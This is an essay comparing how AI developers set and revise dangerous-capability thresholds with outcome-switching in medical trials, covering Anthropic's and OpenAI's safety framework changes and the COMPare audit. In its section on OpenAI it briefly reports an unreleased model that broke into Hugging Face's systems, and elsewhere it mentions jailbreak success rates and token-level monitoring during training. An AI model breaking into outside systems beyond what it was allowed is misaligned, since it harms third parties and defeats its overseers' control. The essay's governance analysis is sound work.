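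McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a registered rule, in which a developer moves a model to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions. One condition is that the model raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points, and another is that testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time. A model with results of 29 points and 39% would meet neither, so a developer should also register what it will do about near misses.

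In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard, which they had helped to write, to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully satisfied for at least one evaluation, and another eight were partly satisfied. No report even partly satisfied the other seven.

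No developer stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic came closest by publishing thresholds for individual benchmarks, but it did not explain how results on several benchmarks would combine to indicate higher risk. OpenAI had set "indicative thresholds" internally, and Reed and colleagues suggest that it share them more publicly.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see only that it had improved somewhat. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the others. The experts had taken a harder version of one test. Human scores are a steadier baseline than a developer's own earlier models.

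OpenAI's report on o3 shows that a test's format can hide a change. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When they had to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The easier format may have reached its ceiling, so no cutoff could have revealed the improvement.

The three reports are well over a year old and came out before the standard. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. They also chose some of the most detailed reports available, so the average developer probably disclosed less.

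Reed and colleagues recommend that developers publicly register a set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected. They do not want the registration to be binding, because the science is still uncertain and developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. A developer could change its interpretation after learning something new, but McCaslin and colleagues would expect it to acknowledge the change openly.

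## Changing a threshold after it has been set

Medical journals also expect researchers to acknowledge changes to a trial's plan, and researchers often have good reasons to make them. The arthritis trial needed 156 patients, assuming a standard deviation of 20 points. Suppose that halfway through, a statistician looks at all the scores together, without knowing who took which drug, and finds a standard deviation of 25. The trial would then need 244 patients to detect the same 9-point difference. Enlarging the trial is a correction, because the statistician can learn almost nothing from the spread of the pooled scores about which drug is doing better.

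Now suppose the researchers look at the results for each drug, find no significant gain in physical function, and make pain the primary outcome because pain improved. Pain may well be the better measure, but they would not have looked for one if function had improved, so the trial no longer protects against a lucky result. Protocol amendments carry dates because an amendment made before anyone saw the results is far more credible than the same amendment made afterwards.

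### Switched outcomes in medical journals

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked how often researchers switch outcomes without saying so. They took all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and compared the outcomes in each report with those the researchers had specified before the trial began, using dated protocols or, failing that, old versions of the registry entry.

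All five journals endorse CONSORT, the general guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT allows researchers to change an outcome after a trial starts if they report the change and the reason. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted declared changes as correct, and wrote to the journal about every trial with an undeclared change.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
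|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 74 of 97 | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

So 87% of the trials needed a letter. Researchers correctly reported only 55% of their planned secondary outcomes, and they declared only 14% of the new outcomes as new. (The *BMJ*'s low score comes from three trials and means little.)

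In its reply, the *New England Journal of Medicine* said it used its own judgement to decide which outcomes to report. *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect the main results, but readers can't judge that without seeing the original outcomes. Several editors seemed not to understand that CONSORT allows outcomes to be changed if the change is declared. Some thought protocols were more reliable than registry entries, but only 29 of the 67 trials had a publicly available protocol dating from before the trial began.

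Goldacre and colleagues did not judge researchers' motives, so their audit does not show how many switched outcomes to get a better result. But researchers had the opportunity, because the trials had an average of 12 planned secondary outcomes. If 12 outcomes were independent, a useless drug would have a 46% chance of a significant result on at least one of them. In eight studies included in an earlier review that they cite, switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

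The researchers also changed their own plan. At the end of the study, after they had seen the data, they added two outcomes because of what the editors had said. One was the number of trials with a public protocol. They declared the additions and gave their reasons, so readers can discount these outcomes if they wish.

AI developers mostly pass this first test, since they announce changes to their frameworks. The harder questions are who made the change, what results they had already seen, whether the developer still reports results against the old threshold, and what the change allows the developer to do.

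### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with plans for the company and stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies do not.

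One of several reasons Anthropic gave was a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so these tests no longer provide strong evidence of either low or high risk. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

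The ambiguity is a poor reason to drop the pledge. Regulators don't approve a drug when its trial is inconclusive. Anthropic had already taken a similar approach by adding safeguards as a precaution in doubtful cases, and could have continued to do so.

Anthropic's better reason is that one company may be unable to build the safeguards that later models need. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes security against top-priority operations by the most capable states as "currently not possible". A company that had promised to wait for such security might wait for years while its rivals continued developing models. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would go against the intent of the policy.

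In an invented example, a careful developer's models do a third as much harm per user as its rivals' models. If the developer pauses and more than a third of its users move to the rivals, total harm goes up. The example leaves out the chance that a pause would also slow the rivals or persuade a government to act.

Critics would understandably call this a broken promise. The pledge was meant for a situation in which safeguards were expensive and a model might be dangerous, and Anthropic withdrew it as that situation approached. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the rewrite, replies that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the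 mast".

That defence describes the text accurately. However, a pledge that its author can withdraw gives little assurance to anyone who relies on it. Anthropic also wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had admitted it was becoming hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its AI research threshold, so it had a good idea of which commitments would soon become burdensome. In its favour, it made the change before concluding that any model needed the higher safeguards, and it explained its reasons at length.

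GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, sides narrowly with Anthropic in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow in practice, but it worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### A new threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. Its August 2026 risk report applied a new definition for novel weapons, which Anthropic had added to its policy on 26 May. The table compares the February wording with that in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

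| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" people make or obtain a weapon and use it | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce experts who are now the main barrier |
| Who it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| How bad the weapon could be | "Far beyond" catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
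| Compared with what | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The new wording is partly a correction. It includes a fixed baseline, and an evaluator can ask the fairly definite question of whether a team could now do without one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. It is also stricter in one respect, because a weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19 to count.

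But the change in the first row makes the threshold much harder to reach. Suppose a team has already recruited a specialist, and a model cuts the team's work from five years to one. The model has helped the team significantly without substituting for anyone, so it could meet the old definition but not the new one.

The change matters for models Anthropic already has. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant uplift but does not consider the new threshold met. Under the February wording, accepting this would have come close to conceding that the models had crossed the threshold, although that wording also required harm far beyond that of COVID-19.

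thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the loss of scarce experts as a barrier a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic says just that the new wording should "better track the threat model of concern". It does not say which results it had seen, or how its existing models would have fared under the old wording. Nor did anyone outside the company have to agree. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees. The trustees have no veto.

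If a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic would not have to stop. It plans to respond by extending its existing protections to more uses and warning policymakers. It would also have to discuss in its risk reports whether it meets the standard it recommends to the industry, which probably includes security against well-resourced thieves. Narrowing the threshold would mainly let Anthropic avoid a public admission and some expensive work. A drug company gains more by switching a trial's outcome measure, but Anthropic's incentive is still a reason for suspicion.

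On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards that same month. Anthropic reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to misuse a model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal one anyway. This argument was plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

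### OpenAI rewrites its framework

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the announcement to Astra's possible Critical rating and to another unreleased model that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

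The worst time to change a threshold is when a model is close to crossing it, because the developer can move the threshold out of the model's reach. OpenAI could have done this with Astra, but on 1 September it classified the model as Critical under its existing framework and accepted the stronger safeguards that came with the rating. Developers should generally judge the current model by the old rule before they write a new one.

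The changes that OpenAI has described in detail are also stricter than the earlier rules. Constantin reports that new monitoring checks every token a model processes and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It is compulsory during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's capabilities, so there was good reason to change the rule afterwards.

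OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework yet. It updated its Model Spec on 29 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, but that document describes how its models should behave, not when one is too dangerous to release. The new framework could at least fix a fault that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found in the 2025 version, which did not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

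It is also unclear who is doing the rewriting. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Clauses about rivals

A developer can also write an exception into the rule beforehand. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must remain more protective than that developer and must judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", according to the conditions quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

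This is better than a change with no warning, because everyone knows the exception exists. But it can still permit a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 80% and still be much more protective than the rival, but 20 times as many attempts would get through. Whether that meaningfully increases the overall risk depends on how many attackers would have used the rival's model anyway. OpenAI makes that estimate itself, and it gives no number for what counts as a meaningful increase.

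Anthropic's clauses work differently, because they say when it will be stricter. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its AI research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety measures, and delay if necessary.

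The clauses do not commit Anthropic to delay in the case it worries about most, in which competitors are close behind and careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it. These clauses may already matter, because Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met in November. Both depend on evidence about competitors' unreleased models and safeguards, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

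Anthropic's policy adds a useful check for cases where the company thinks AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry and justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The board and the trustees must both approve the risk report, and Anthropic must publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. OpenAI could copy this by requiring someone other than its management to approve any relaxation of its requirements.

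### Flexible judgement and binding thresholds

The best argument for flexibility is that a developer can set a threshold in good faith and then find that it measures the wrong thing. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) reports a small pilot in which an AI judge graded 54 answers from language models and Reynolds compared its labels with his own. Depending on the type of label, the two agreed on 67% to 98% of answers. High agreement was easy to reach because 46 of the 54 answers complied with the rules, so a judge that called every answer compliant would have been right 85% of the time. The real judge did not match Reynolds on any of the answers he had labelled as safety risks.

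A team that had fixed 80% agreement as its pass mark could have approved a judge that misses the dangerous answers. The team should withdraw the pass mark and explain the flaw, even after seeing the results. Reynolds says that his results do not justify certifying a model for release. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, similarly arguing that predefined tests could miss new risks or be far too cautious.

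The strongest argument against letting developers change a threshold is that they will find flaws mostly in the thresholds that constrain them. thezvi expects a developer whose model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would rather developers honoured a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will rationalise. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But when the rules are flexible, past good decisions give outsiders little assurance about the next one, when commercial pressure may be greater.

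Other people can rely on a binding threshold. A rival is freer to be careful if it knows that others will be, and a government can plan around a limit that will not change. The main objection to binding thresholds is that a developer that can never loosen a rule will avoid setting a strict one. thezvi accepts this, and wants a much higher bar for changes rather than a ban on them. The February rewrite showed that a voluntary rule binds a company only as long as the company wants it to.

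Both objections are weaker if loosening a threshold is harder than tightening it. A developer could tighten a threshold at any time. To loosen one, it would have to publish the reason, apply the new version only to models it has not yet started training, and report results against both versions for a year. Anthropic would then judge its current models by both definitions of a novel weapon, and readers could see what difference the new one made.

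That would still leave AI developers less blinded than the statistician in the arthritis trial. Someone with no stake in the release should therefore have to approve any loosening of the threshold, after seeing the same test results as the developer.
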